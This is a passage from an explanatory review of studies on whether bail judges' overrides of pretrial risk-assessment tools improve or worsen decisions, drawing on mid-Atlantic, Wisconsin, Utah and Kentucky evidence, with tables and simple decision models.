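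Angelova and colleagues estimate that overrides made release decisions less accurate. With each judge's release rate held constant, the rate of missed court dates or new arrests was on average 2.4 percentage points higher (standard error 0.5) than if the tool had made the decisions. They estimate that this amounts to about 300 extra offences a year, at a cost to society of about $2.8 million.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and they report the same figure in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. The standard error is 6.1 points, so the true share is probably above 78%. Before the adjustment for chance, 76% of the individual estimates were worse than the tool. The adjustment raises the share because the average judge was well below the tool, so more judges looked better than it by luck than looked worse by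 luck. A second method of correction gave 92%.

Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the problem is noise. They built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the same facts that the tool used, then estimated how judges would have done if they had always followed their own usual pattern. Such judges would have been only about 0.5 points worse than the tool. The other 1.9 points came from decisions that departed from the pattern. When the model also included the other facts in the report, such as homelessness and a missing phone number, the unexplained part was still 1.7 points. The judges' general ideas about who is risky were therefore not much worse than the tool's. Most of the gap came from case-by-case exceptions, as one would expect if overrides were noise.

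### Why releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate

Of the people the judges released, 15.9% missed a court date or had a new arrest. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the city had released everyone. The lower rate seems incompatible with judges having any ability to identify risky people, because also releasing the riskiest should raise the rate.

Releasing everyone would lower the failure rate only if the detained defendants were less likely to fail than those released. The judges released 31,350 people, of whom about 4,985 failed. If all 37,855 defendants had been released and 14.7% had failed, there would have been about 5,565 failures. The additional 580 would have come from the 6,505 people who stayed in jail, a failure rate of about 9%. Releasing everyone would therefore lower the failure rate but add roughly 580 failures over three and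 a half years. The city would also jail about 1,950 fewer people a year, which Angelova and colleagues value at about $58 million annually in recovered earnings and government benefits. That is about twenty times what they estimate the city would save by ranking people better at the current release rates.

The study's most quoted claim, that most judges would do better by flipping a coin, is based on the same comparison. If a court chose at random whom to release, those released would be representative of all defendants, and 14.7% of them would fail. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of judges did worse than that.

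This claim is much weaker than the finding that judges did worse than the tool. The 69% has a standard error of 14.1, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges. The 14.7% has a standard error of 1.0, which means the rate at which detained people would have failed could be anywhere from about zero to 20%. A rate of 9% would also be surprisingly low for people who averaged twice as many prior arrests as those released. The result also depends on how the researchers adjust for judges' shifts. Without that adjustment, the share of judges who did worse than random release falls to 41%, while the share who did worse than the tool rises to 97%.

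The type of misconduct also matters:

| Outcome counted | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Missed date or new arrest | 90% | 69% |
| Missed date only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrest only | 89% | 84% |
| Violent arrest only | 94% | 92% |
| Estimated cost to society | 91% | 80% |

Most judges predicted missed court dates better than chance, though usually not as well as the tool. They did badly at predicting new arrests. New arrests dominate the combined measure because 74% of the people who failed had a new arrest and no missed court date. In felony cases, only 14% of judges did worse than random release, compared with 80% in other cases, but the share who did worse than the tool was close to 80% in both. It is fair to conclude that most of these judges ranked people less accurately than the tool, but not that they were guessing.

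### Were the detained riskier than the estimates imply?

All of these results depend on the trend that Angelova and colleagues extended across judges. If the detained defendants were more dangerous than that trend suggests, the judges' overrides were more accurate than these results indicate.

The tool recommended releasing 31,992 people, almost the same number as the judges released. By a rough calculation from the study's counts, about 27% of the 3,784 people whom judges detained against the tool's advice would have had to fail for its choices to produce the judges' failure rate of 15.9%. That is nearly double the rate among people whom judges released on the tool's advice, and almost as high as the rate among released people with the worst scores.

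A failure rate of 27% is conceivable for this group. Its members had almost twice as many prior arrests as others whom the tool recommended releasing (13 on average, against 7), and 52% of them were on probation or parole, against 18%. But the tool already counts those facts, so what judges knew beyond the record would probably have had to be very informative for them to do as well as the tool. The extrapolated trend implies a failure rate of about 9% for this group, with a margin of error that reaches a little above 20%. The true rate could therefore be well above the trend's estimate, and judges as a whole would still have done worse than the tool.

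Other ways of drawing the trend support the same conclusion. With a curve instead of a straight line, an estimated 98% of judges did worse than the tool. The estimates were between 88% and 92% under the most and least favourable assumptions about the tool's failure rate between one score and the next.

### Judges may want something else

A judge who considers more than missed court dates and new arrests could look unskilled even when her decisions do exactly what she intends. The law in this city leaves little room for that, since bail judges may consider only those two risks. Within those limits, though, she might still care far more about violence than about a missed hearing.

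When the researchers counted only violent arrests, 94% of the judges did worse than the tool, and 91% did worse when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its cost. If a focus on serious misconduct explained the results, judges should have looked better on these measures. They did comparatively well on missed court dates, the less serious outcome, perhaps partly because the tool's recommendation to detain depends only on its new-arrest score. A court that cared mainly about attendance would have used the tool differently.

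Judges might also have aims that the law doesn't allow, such as keeping students or young people out of jail. Angelova and colleagues checked for this by comparing judges with the tool separately within groups of defendants. A judge who is lenient with the young will release too many risky young people, but this preference gives her no reason to misrank one young defendant against another. At least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in every group the researchers tried, whether they divided people by age, race, education or the seriousness of the charge. The comparison doesn't rule out aims that vary within the groups, such as sparing people who care for a sick parent, but such an aim could explain the results only if it were common among judges and favoured people who are especially likely to fail.

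### Money bail decides many of the releases

Money bail makes the results harder to interpret, more so than judges' aims do. The study counts 3,142 people as lenient overrides because they were released before trial, but 82% of them had money bail. In a typical lenient override, then, the defendant got out by paying the bail the judge set, not because the judge decided that a high-risk person should go home.

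Some judges may have expected the bail amount to keep such a man in jail. Others may have set bail for a low-risk woman and expected her to pay it. If she couldn't, the study counts her detention as a harsh override, even though the judge didn't intend one. If so, part of the gap between judges and the tool depends more on which defendants could raise the money than on how well judges assess risk. This would also help explain why detained defendants look so safe in the estimates, since people who can't afford bail aren't necessarily dangerous.

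Angelova and colleagues reply that judges in this city could detain people outright when no other conditions would keep the public safe. A judge who sets bail instead has chosen to let release depend on whether the defendant can pay, and the resulting failures are a consequence of her choice. Counting those failures against her seems right for measuring what overrides do, but it is less convincing for measuring her skill at predicting misconduct, because a judge who sets bail also has to predict who can pay, and the report had no information about the defendant's finances.

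Rambachan tried to address the same problem in New York by treating the decision as a choice between release without conditions and setting bail. He then tested whether judges made mistakes in their combined predictions of whether defendants could pay bail and whether they would come to court. At least 32% of the judges made such mistakes. If poor predictions about payment account for much of the error, a court might get some of the benefit of fewer overrides by using less money bail, while leaving judges free to disagree with the tool.

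### Five-minute hearings in one city

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had little opportunity to override well. They generally decided from the report before the hearing began. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked him no questions. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders offered only perfunctory information. Judges who had time to question defendants and hear from both sides might make better overrides.

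Pretrial officers also contributed to some of the judges' harsh overrides. With a supervisor's approval, they could recommend departing from the tool's advice, and when they did, it was almost always in favour of detention. They had made such a recommendation in 31% of the cases where judges detained someone against the tool's advice, so they share responsibility for any mistakes in those cases.

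People who hold this view can reply that rushed hearings are normal. Kentucky's judges decided by telephone in a few minutes, and DeMichele and colleagues describe it as common for judges to decide in a couple of minutes with little information. In New York, lawyers for both sides take part in hearings, so the state offers a partial test of whether fuller hearings help. Rambachan still found systematic mistakes among some of the busiest judges there, but the New York test differs too much from the mid-Atlantic one to show whether the hearings improved judges' decisions.

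The tool may also be unusual. The city developed it on local defendants and updated it several times. When Angelova and colleagues replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the failure rate fell by only another 0.4 points, so little more could be predicted from those facts than the checklist already predicted. A court that borrows a tool built elsewhere may have a weaker one, which would leave its judges more room to improve on it.

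The best evidence for this view on a tool developed elsewhere comes from DeMichele and colleagues' study of a county jail system. They calculated PSA new-arrest scores for all 28,188 people in their sample and ranked them by score. They estimated that releasing people in that order, starting with the lowest scores, could reduce pretrial detention by 7% without increasing new arrests, or reduce new arrests by 13% without reducing releases.

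These results point the same way as the mid-Atlantic ones but are weaker evidence. The researchers calculated the scores after the decisions were made, to see what the tool could have contributed, so the decisions were not overrides. The estimates also depend on forecasts from recorded facts. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that such forecasts may be badly biased when judges act on information missing from the data. DeMichele and colleagues' model did include whether the court had set a bond or released the person on recognizance, which may capture a little of what the judge knew but can't capture most of it.

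Judges often do have such information. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines the written reasons of judges in Harris County, Texas, in cases where a statistical model had failed to explain the decision. Some of the failures came from errors in the data. In others, the judge knew about a case in another county or had details of the crime that the database left out, such as how brutal an assault had been.

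Unexplained decisions are therefore not always arbitrary, but a judge can have a real reason for an override and still be wrong about the risk. A brutal assault may be a sign that a defendant will be arrested again, or it may mostly reflect how serious the present case is. In the mid-Atlantic city, where researchers could compare judges' overrides with estimated outcomes, the overrides made the results worse on average.

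## The view that judges do as well as the tool or better

People who regard overrides as useful corrections point first to how little a checklist covers. Suppose Ruth, the shoplifter in the Kentucky example, is 30 and missed her court date last year. Under the PSA scoring rule that Ben-Michael and colleagues set out, her failure-to-appear score counts 1 point for her open case, 1 for her earlier conviction and 2 for the missed date, which converts to 4 out of 6. Her new-arrest score counts 3, 1 and 1 for the same facts, which also converts to 4. The new charge adds nothing to either score, so both would still be 4 if police had arrested her for stabbing someone, and only the separate flag for violence would change.

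On this view, what judges know about a case makes up for their inconsistency. A judge who has read the police report knows what the defendant is accused of doing, and may learn why the defendant missed court. A judge who releases people the tool would detain may also be correcting a cut-off that is too strict, even if she ranks people's risk no better than the tool does.

The main evidence comes from two randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The tool's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Wisconsin but much more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah.

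### The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

Court staff in Dane County gave the judge a PSA printout only in even-numbered cases. The judge's main choice at the first hearing was between cash bail and a signature bond, the county's name for release on recognizance. The published analyses cover 1,891 people from the trial's first year, about 40% of the cases enrolled. Ben-Michael and colleagues still described the data as interim in September 2025. The papers pool all the decisions, so they can't show how judges in the county differ.

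| | Tool recommended signature bond | Tool recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the printout** | | |
| Judge chose signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge chose cash bail | 89 | 149 |
| **With the printout** | | |
| Judge chose signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail | 70 | 173 |

The tool recommended cash bail for 36% of people, and the judge set it for 25%. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 24.5% of cases with the printout and just over 30% without it. The disagreements without the printout weren't overrides, because the judge hadn't seen the recommendation.

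The printout had some influence on the judge. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge set it in 52% of cases with the printout and 43% without it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge set cash bail in 11% of cases with the printout and 15% without it. These shifts cancelled out, and the judge issued exactly 705 signature bonds in each half of the trial. Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

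The printout seemed to make the judge more lenient with women at every risk level and stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky. In the raw counts, the share of women given cash bail fell from 21% to 16%, while the share of men rose from 26% to 28%. Only 400 of the 1,891 people were women, so a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the printout made the judge more accurate

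Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: a signature bond followed by a new arrest, and cash bail for someone who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. They repeat the analysis for missed court dates and violent arrests. The printout made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error, or to their total, for any of the three outcomes.

The first-year counts that Imai and colleagues published allow a rough version of the calculation. With the printout, the judge made about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases on new arrests, 0.8 more on missed court dates and 2.0 more on violent arrests. The margins of error are about 7 either way for the first two and 5 for the third. (The team later revised its outcome data and adjusted for defendants' characteristics, so its own estimates will differ somewhat.)

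The trial was unlikely to detect a benefit of realistic size. The printout raised the judge's agreement with the tool by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Even if that whole increase had come from corrected mistakes, errors would have fallen by fewer than 6 per 100 cases, which is within the margin of error for new arrests. The result is therefore weak evidence that the judge had nothing to learn from the tool.

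The evidence that the judge chose the right exceptions is also weak. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at the people for whom the tool recommended cash bail. A judge who used that advice well would set bail for more of the people who would cause problems if released, and would go on releasing the others. They found no significant evidence that the judge did this, and concluded that the judge does not necessarily override the tool correctly.

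### The judge compared with the tool alone

The finding that favours judges comes from a different comparison, between the judge's decisions and what would have happened if the county had automatically followed the tool's recommendations. Only cases where the judge and the tool disagreed affect the result. In the 943 cases without a printout, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and set cash bail for 89 people for whom it recommended a signature bond.

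The court's records show how the 195 behaved on signature bonds. Suppose that a third of them, 65 people, had a new arrest, slightly more than the 30% among everyone the judge released this way. Nobody knows how the 89 would have behaved on signature bonds, so the comparison has a best case and a worst case for the tool:

| Errors by the tool, compared with the judge | If none of the 89 would have had a new arrest | If all 89 would have |
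|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary cash bail | 41 more | 130 more |
| Signature bond followed by a new arrest | 65 fewer | 24 more |
| Total errors | 24 fewer | 154 more |

Whatever the 89 would have done, the tool orders more unnecessary cash bail in this example. Either side could have the lower total.

The trial's results show the same pattern. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have ordered substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, while the difference in signature bonds followed by a new arrest was generally not significant. They describe the tool's decisions as less accurate than the judge's, but for new arrests overall, the evidence clearly supports this only for unnecessary bail.

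### How bad is unnecessary cash bail?

Whether the judge or the tool did better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues add the two together with a weight:

$$R = \text{FN} + \ell \times \text{FP}$$

FN is the share of cases in which a new arrest follows a signature bond, and FP is the share with unnecessary cash bail. The weight $\ell$ measures how bad unnecessary cash bail is compared with a signature bond followed by a new arrest, and it is 1 if they are equally bad.

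Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge did significantly better than the tool when the weight $\ell$ was at least 1.78 for new arrests, 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent arrests. Below those values, the data don't show which did better. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better.

These results look like strong support for the judge, but the measure sets a very high bar for cash bail. Let $p$ be a person's chance of a new arrest on a signature bond. Setting cash bail adds $\ell(1-p)$ to the expected loss, and a signature bond adds $p$, so cash bail is the better choice only if

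$$p > \frac{\ell}{1+\ell}$$

If setting cash bail unnecessarily counts as much as releasing someone who is then arrested, cash bail is the better choice only when the chance of a new arrest is above 50%. If unnecessary cash bail counts 1.78 times as much, the chance must be above 64%. Only about a quarter of the people in the trial had a new arrest, so few of them can have been that risky. A judge who rarely sets cash bail will therefore do well on this measure even if he is poor at telling risky people from safe ones.

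The result for violent arrests, which appears to favour the judge most, has the same problem. About 5% of people had a violent arrest, so almost any cash bail counts as unnecessary on that measure, and the tool recommended cash bail more often than the judge set it. Each measure also covers only one outcome. If the tool recommends cash bail because someone is likely to miss court, and that person misses court but is not arrested again, the cash bail still counts as unnecessary on the new-arrest measure.

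The trial is therefore better evidence that the county's recommendations were too harsh than that the judge was good at spotting exceptions. Using a different method, Imai and colleagues similarly found the recommendations unnecessarily severe unless a county puts great weight on preventing new crimes and missed court dates. They suggested that the same might be true of judges' own decisions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases in which a judge should follow the tool. They found only those with fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new arrests, plus the flag for violence. Following the tool in those cases lowered the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points under worst-case assumptions. Their method keeps the judge's decision unless the tool's would be better even in the worst case, so it would miss many cases in which the tool is probably better. Rambachan's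 New York results also favoured a statistical rule for very risky people, but did so for very safe people as well.

### A language model in the judge's place

The method works for any rule a researcher can apply to the case files, so Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model, Llama 3. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the same facts the PSA uses, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. They instructed it to release people if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high, and to set cash bail if the risk of missed court dates or new arrests was too high.

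Llama 3's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions and would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail. As with the PSA, the difference in releases followed by misconduct was generally not significant.

This result is weak evidence of what current models could do, since Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far behind them. The test also had limits that a better model wouldn't fix. The model lacked the police officer's account that the judge had. It also had to decide how much risk was "too high", so its poor result may reflect a strict cut-off more than a poor ranking of defendants.

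### The Utah trial

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which covered 9,855 people in Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan counties. The researchers randomized by defendant, so a person who was arrested again stayed in the same half of the trial. They analysed only first arrests. The trial excluded people with out-of-state records that Utah's software couldn't read.

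Utah's judges made the first decision from a file, without a hearing, so neither lawyers nor the defendant addressed them. The judges read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer about what had happened, the results of any criminal-history search they chose to run and, in half the cases, the PSA.

The table gives each group's share of cases and, in brackets, the share of that group with a new arrest within two years. "Release" means release without cash bail.

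| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 13.3% (9.8%) | 18.0% (11.8%) |
| Release | Cash bail | 52.7% (14.0%) | 46.1% (14.8%) |
| Something stricter | Release | 5.0% (17.4%) | 5.6% (15.9%) |
| Something stricter | Cash bail | 29.0% (23.1%) | 30.3% (23.9%) |

When the tool recommended release, judges who hadn't seen the PSA set cash bail about 80% of the time, and judges who had seen it still did so 72% of the time. Harsh overrides like these were far less common in Dane County.

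The figures partly support the idea that judges noticed things the tool missed. When judges decided without the PSA, people for whom the tool recommended release had more new arrests if they got cash bail than if they were released (14.0% against 9.8%), even though some of those given bail must have spent part of the two years in jail. But the tool recommends release across a range of scores, and the judges may have set bail for people near the top of that range. Cash bail might also cause some arrests, for example if people lose their jobs while they try to raise the money.

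The tool's recommendations were clearly informative too. Among people the judges released without seeing the PSA, 17.4% of those for whom it recommended something stricter had a new arrest, compared with 9.8% of the others.

Judges who saw the PSA released 23.6% of people, compared with 18.3% for judges who didn't. Applying the Dane County method to the table gives a rough estimate that, per 1,000 cases, judges with the PSA ordered about 45 fewer unnecessary cash bails (give or take 15), and about 8 more of their releases led to a new arrest (give or take 6). This is an improvement if unnecessary cash bail is at least a fifth as bad as a release followed by a new arrest.

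The Utah evidence therefore counts against the view that judges do as well without the tool, at least for judges who set cash bail as often as these did. But they may have become more accurate on this measure simply because they set less bail, rather than because the PSA helped them rank defendants better.

### A score based on what release changes

The error counts used so far leave out what happens after a judge sets cash bail. In Utah, many people given cash bail were arrested again, and none of those arrests count as the judge's errors. Imai and colleagues argue that this flaw is built into risk scores, because they predict what a person will do if released but not whether cash bail would change that.

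Defendants fall into four types, depending on whether they would have a new arrest if released without cash bail and if given cash bail. "Safe" defendants would have no new arrest under either decision, and "hopeless" defendants would have one under both. "Preventable" defendants would have one only if released without cash bail, and "backlash" defendants only if given cash bail. A risk score can't distinguish preventable defendants from hopeless ones, because both would have a new arrest if released without cash bail. It also can't distinguish safe defendants from backlash ones, because neither would.

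A simplified version of their framework shows the consequences. Let $p_0$ be the chance of a new arrest if the judge releases someone without cash bail and $p_1$ the chance if the judge sets it. Count an arrest after release as a loss of 1, an arrest after cash bail as a loss of $k$, and cash bail itself as a loss of $c$. Cash bail is then the better choice if

$$p_0 > c + k\,p_1$$

Suppose two men each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if released. Cash bail would cut the first man's chance to 10% but leave the second man's at 30%. Suppose also that the harm of cash bail itself is 0.1, on a scale where an arrest after release counts as 1, and that $k$ is the weight given to an arrest after cash bail. Using an ordinary risk score in effect sets $k$ to zero, so both men get cash bail, because 0.1 is less than 0.3. If an arrest after cash bail is just as bad as any other, $k$ is 1. The expected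 harm of cash bail is then 0.2 for the first man, who still gets it, and 0.4 for the second, who is released because 0.4 is more than 0.3.

The full framework also allows for regret, a further penalty for choosing one option when the other would have led to no arrest. Imai and colleagues call a score built on predictions of this kind a triage score, though they don't construct one that a court could use. They use the Utah data to show how much the choice of values matters. The larger the assumed penalty for cash bail, the more often judges with the PSA did better than judges without it. With a small penalty for regret, the best simple rule called for much less cash bail when it took account of missed court dates after cash bail.

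Unlike the comparison of judges with and without the PSA, these estimates depend on the assumption that when two people's files look alike, the reason one got cash bail and the other didn't has nothing to do with how they would behave. Imai and colleagues obtained the files the judges read, including the officers' accounts, which makes the assumption more believable than in most bail studies. It could still fail, for instance if a judge remembered a defendant from an earlier case.

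A triage score would also change how researchers grade overrides. Suppose a judge releases the second man against the tool's advice because she sees that cash bail wouldn't change his behaviour. If he is then arrested again, researchers who look only at risk count her decision as an error, even though cash bail would have done no better. Judges could therefore be better than a risk score suggests, but the Utah results don't show whether they can tell who would respond to cash bail.

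### How the trials fit with the same-release-rate studies

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate and found that most judges in their mid-Atlantic city did worse. The Wisconsin trial tests the recommendations at the county's own cut-off, which may explain why its result seems to contradict theirs.

The same judge can do better than the tool on the first comparison and worse on the second, as a hypothetical example shows. Of 1,000 defendants, 250 would be arrested again if released without cash bail. The tool recommends cash bail for 360 defendants, and the judge sets it for 250.

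| | Cash bail | Unnecessary | Released | New arrests | Arrest rate among released | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool at its own cut-off | 360 | 230 | 640 | 120 | 18.8% | 350 |
| Judge | 250 | 165 | 750 | 165 | 22% | 330 |
| Tool at the judge's release rate | 250 | 150 | 750 | 150 | 20% | 300 |

The judge makes 20 fewer errors than the tool does at the tool's own cut-off, so the judge does better on a test like Wisconsin's. But when the tool releases as many people as the judge, 20% of the people it releases have a new arrest, compared with 22% for the judge. The tool ranks people better, and does worse on the first test because its cut-off is too strict given how that test weights the two kinds of error. The stricter cut-off adds 110 people to the cash bail list, 80 of whom would have had no new arrest.

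The first result reverses if unnecessary cash bail is only half as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. The tool's weighted total at its own cut-off is then 235, and the judge's is 247.5. The second result stays the same, because the tool makes fewer errors of both kinds than the judge when it releases the same number of people.

Judges in the two places also behaved more alike than the conclusions suggest. When the tool recommended the milder option, the Dane County judge overrode it 11% of the time, compared with 12% in the mid-Atlantic city. When it recommended the harsher option, the rates were 48% and 54%. But the tool recommended the harsher option for 35% of people in Dane County's printout cases and only about 16% in the mid-Atlantic city. An equally lenient judge would therefore have had more overly harsh recommendations to correct in Dane County.

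The cut-off may not explain the whole difference. The mid-Atlantic judges had rushed hearings and a tool built for their city, so the Dane County judge may have been compared with a weaker tool, or may have made better use of private information. Researchers could test this by applying Ben-Michael and colleagues' method to a more lenient version of the PSA's recommendations, with a cut-off that puts 25% of people on cash bail, as the judge did.

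Even if the judge clearly outperformed the tool in that test, the result would be compatible with the mid-Atlantic findings. If 90% of judges do worse than a tool, 10% do as well or better, and the judge in a trial that pools decisions from one county's hearings may be one of them. More cases from Dane County would narrow the margins of error for its judge, but they wouldn't show whether judges elsewhere are as good.

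## The view that overrides reflect caution and fear of blame

A judge can agree with the tool about how risky a defendant is and still reject its recommendation. Some researchers think this explains many overrides. In their view, the judge is protecting herself rather than making a different prediction, because voters and newspapers may blame her if a defendant she releases hurts someone, while hardly anyone will notice if she jails one who would have caused no trouble.

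In their American Constitution Society brief on Kentucky and Virginia, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac attribute this caution to judges' concern about keeping their jobs. Twenty-nine states, including Kentucky, elect their trial judges, and a reputation for being soft on crime can make a judge lose the next election. They also cite research showing that judges give harsher sentences as their re-election approaches.

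### What a mistake costs the judge

Albright turns this idea into a model of the bail decision. In a simplified version, $p$ is the chance that a defendant will miss court or have a new arrest if released, $C_m$ is the cost to the judge if that happens, and $C_d$ is the cost to the judge of detaining someone. The judge releases the defendant if

$$p \times C_m < C_d, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < \frac{C_d}{C_m}$$

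Suppose the damage to a judge's reputation when a released defendant commits misconduct is five times as bad for her as detaining someone. She then releases people whose chance of misconduct is below 20% and detains everyone else. About four in five of the people just above that cut-off would not have committed misconduct if released.

Now suppose the legislature recommends release for low- and moderate-risk defendants. If one of them is arrested again, the judge can say that she followed the recommendation, and the legislature takes part of the blame. This lowers the weight she gives to misconduct from 10 to 8 and raises her cut-off for detention to 25%. She now releases Ruth, the shoplifter in the earlier example, if Ruth has a 22% chance of misconduct. She still detains a moderate-risk man with a 30% chance, which is a harsh override even though she and the tool agree about his risk.

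A recommendation to detain has the opposite effect, because a judge who releases a defendant against it bears the blame for any misconduct alone. If this raises the weight she gives to misconduct to 12.5, her cut-off for detention falls to 16%.

Albright supports this view with some anecdotes. During New York's bail reforms, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

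In Albright's full model, the harsh option is money bail, which keeps people in jail only if they can't pay. If half of them can't, the judge's expected loss from setting bail is 1 instead of 2, and she sets it for anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. The model also assumes that nobody blames her if the defendant pays and is then arrested again, since she was tough on him. Money bail is therefore an easy way for her to be cautious, which may help explain why most of the lenient overrides in the mid-Atlantic city included money bail. But the assumption is too strong, because critics in the Milwaukee case blamed officials for setting the man's bail too low.

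The model can also produce any release rate, depending on how much weight it assumes judges give to blame, so a strict judge's decisions aren't evidence that she fears blame. Testing the model requires a situation in which the blame judges face changes but their information about defendants doesn't.

### House Bill 463

Kentucky's 2011 bail law, House Bill 463, comes fairly close to such a test. Legislators passed it in February, after the number of incarcerated people had grown rapidly for a decade, and it took effect on June 8.

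The bill required the pretrial officer and the judge to discuss the defendant's risk level during their phone call. Before the bill, this discussion was optional. The bill also made release without money bail the default for everyone at low or moderate risk, though a judge could reject the default with a few words to the officer. It did not change the checklist.

If judges had always followed the default, they would have released every low- and moderate-risk defendant before trial, raising the share released by 37 percentage points, from 63% to 100%. Stevenson and Doleac report that it rose by 4 points, to 67%. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the reform.

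Stevenson's 2018 study of the law found a larger change in bail decisions. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and by more among low- and moderate-risk defendants. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

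Judges varied widely in how often they followed the default. Some released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others released almost none this way. The median judge released 37% without money bail, overriding the default about two thirds of the time.

These results are consistent with the default giving judges a little protection from blame. They are also consistent with judges following a new procedure for a while and then returning to old habits. An explanation based on blame has to account for the decline, since judges could still point to the legislature's recommendation in 2016.

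The bill, which ran to about 150 pages, also made too many other changes for a simple before-and-after comparison to isolate the recommendation's effect. One provision required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, so some of the mildest cases never reached a bail judge. Judges could therefore have looked stricter afterwards even if they had become more lenient with every type of defendant they still saw.

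### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright used the same bill to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Kentucky's judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before the bill added a recommendation in June 2011. If a recommendation matters only because judges learn from it how risky a defendant is, adding one should have changed nothing. If it works by reducing blame, judges should have set "lenient bail" (no money bail) more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk defendants.

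Albright's data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 18, 2011, when Kentucky last changed the checklist, to June 30, 2013. She left out the offences for which the bill directed police to issue citations.

Her first design compares changes in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with changes for high-risk defendants, who serve as the control group because the bill made no recommendation about them. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for the control group, an increase of about half over their earlier rate of 31%.

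The second design uses defendants whose scores were close to the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points, like Ruth, got a recommendation for lenient bail, and someone with 14 did not, although their predicted risk was almost the same. After the bill took effect, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it.

Only part of that gap comes from the recommendation. The judge also heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and people just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the bill, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that from the later gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail 16% of the time, so 6.2 points is a relative increase of close to 40%.

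This calculation assumes that judges always heard the risk level before the bill, when hearing it was still optional. If some did not, part of the 6.2 points comes from judges hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how often judges had heard it, Albright used the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient bail at that cutoff was 7.9 points before the bill and 9.9 points after it. If the label has the same effect whenever a judge hears it, judges must have heard it in about 80% of the earlier cases (7.9 divided by 9.9).

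Let $R$ be the effect of the recommendation at the line between moderate and high risk, $L$ the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and $F$ the effect of the difference in felony records, all in percentage points. Then

$$\text{before: } 0.8L + F = 6.5 \qquad \text{after: } R + L + F = 12.7$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $R = 6.2 - 0.2L$. If fewer felony convictions don't make judges harsher, $F$ is at least zero, so $L$ is at most 8.1. The effect of the recommendation is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Albright's estimate of a 30–40% increase for marginal cases comes from this range.

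The range doesn't account for sampling error. The data cover less than three months before the bill, so the 6.5 and the 80% are both rough estimates, and the true effect could easily lie outside the range.

To avoid the problem of judges who hadn't heard the risk level, Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had none of the checklist's risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk. Lenient bail still became about 15 percentage points more common for them, from a starting rate of 66%.

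Together, these results are good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing what judges know about the defendant. Whether it does so by reducing blame is less clear. Albright argues that the results are consistent with judges gaining "reputational cover", but judges may instead have been deferring to the legislature, or have found it easier to accept a default than to explain rejecting it. The recommendation might even have given judges information about risk. A judge can't tell from the word "moderate" how likely someone is to miss court, and may infer from the legislature's default that the chance is fairly low.

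New information can't easily explain the change in bail for people with no risk factors, because judges already knew they were safe. Fear of blame doesn't explain it very well either. About a third of these people got money bail before the bill, even though they gave judges little reason to expect the kind of misconduct that leads to blame. Habit seems at least as likely an explanation, and a default is a good way to interrupt it.

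The recommendation also left most decisions near the line unchanged. Before the bill, 18% of people with Ruth's score received lenient bail, and the estimated increase in Albright's first design is about 10 percentage points. Roughly seven in ten would therefore still have faced money bail despite the legislature's recommendation against it. The remaining overrides could reflect a fear of blame too strong for the recommendation to offset, but they could equally reflect disagreement about risk, and Albright's results don't show which.

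### Why lenient bail rose more than release

An increase of 30–40% sounds hard to square with a release rate that rose by 4 points. Most of the apparent conflict disappears once the outcomes and defendants are set side by side:

| Outcome | Defendants | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No money bail at the first decision (Albright) | Low and moderate risk | About 15 points, from 31% |
| No money bail at the first decision (Albright) | Near the line between moderate and high risk | 4.6 to 6.2 points, from 16% |
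| Released without having to post bail (Stevenson) | All | 13 points |
| Released before trial (Stevenson) | Low and moderate risk | 4 points, from 63% |

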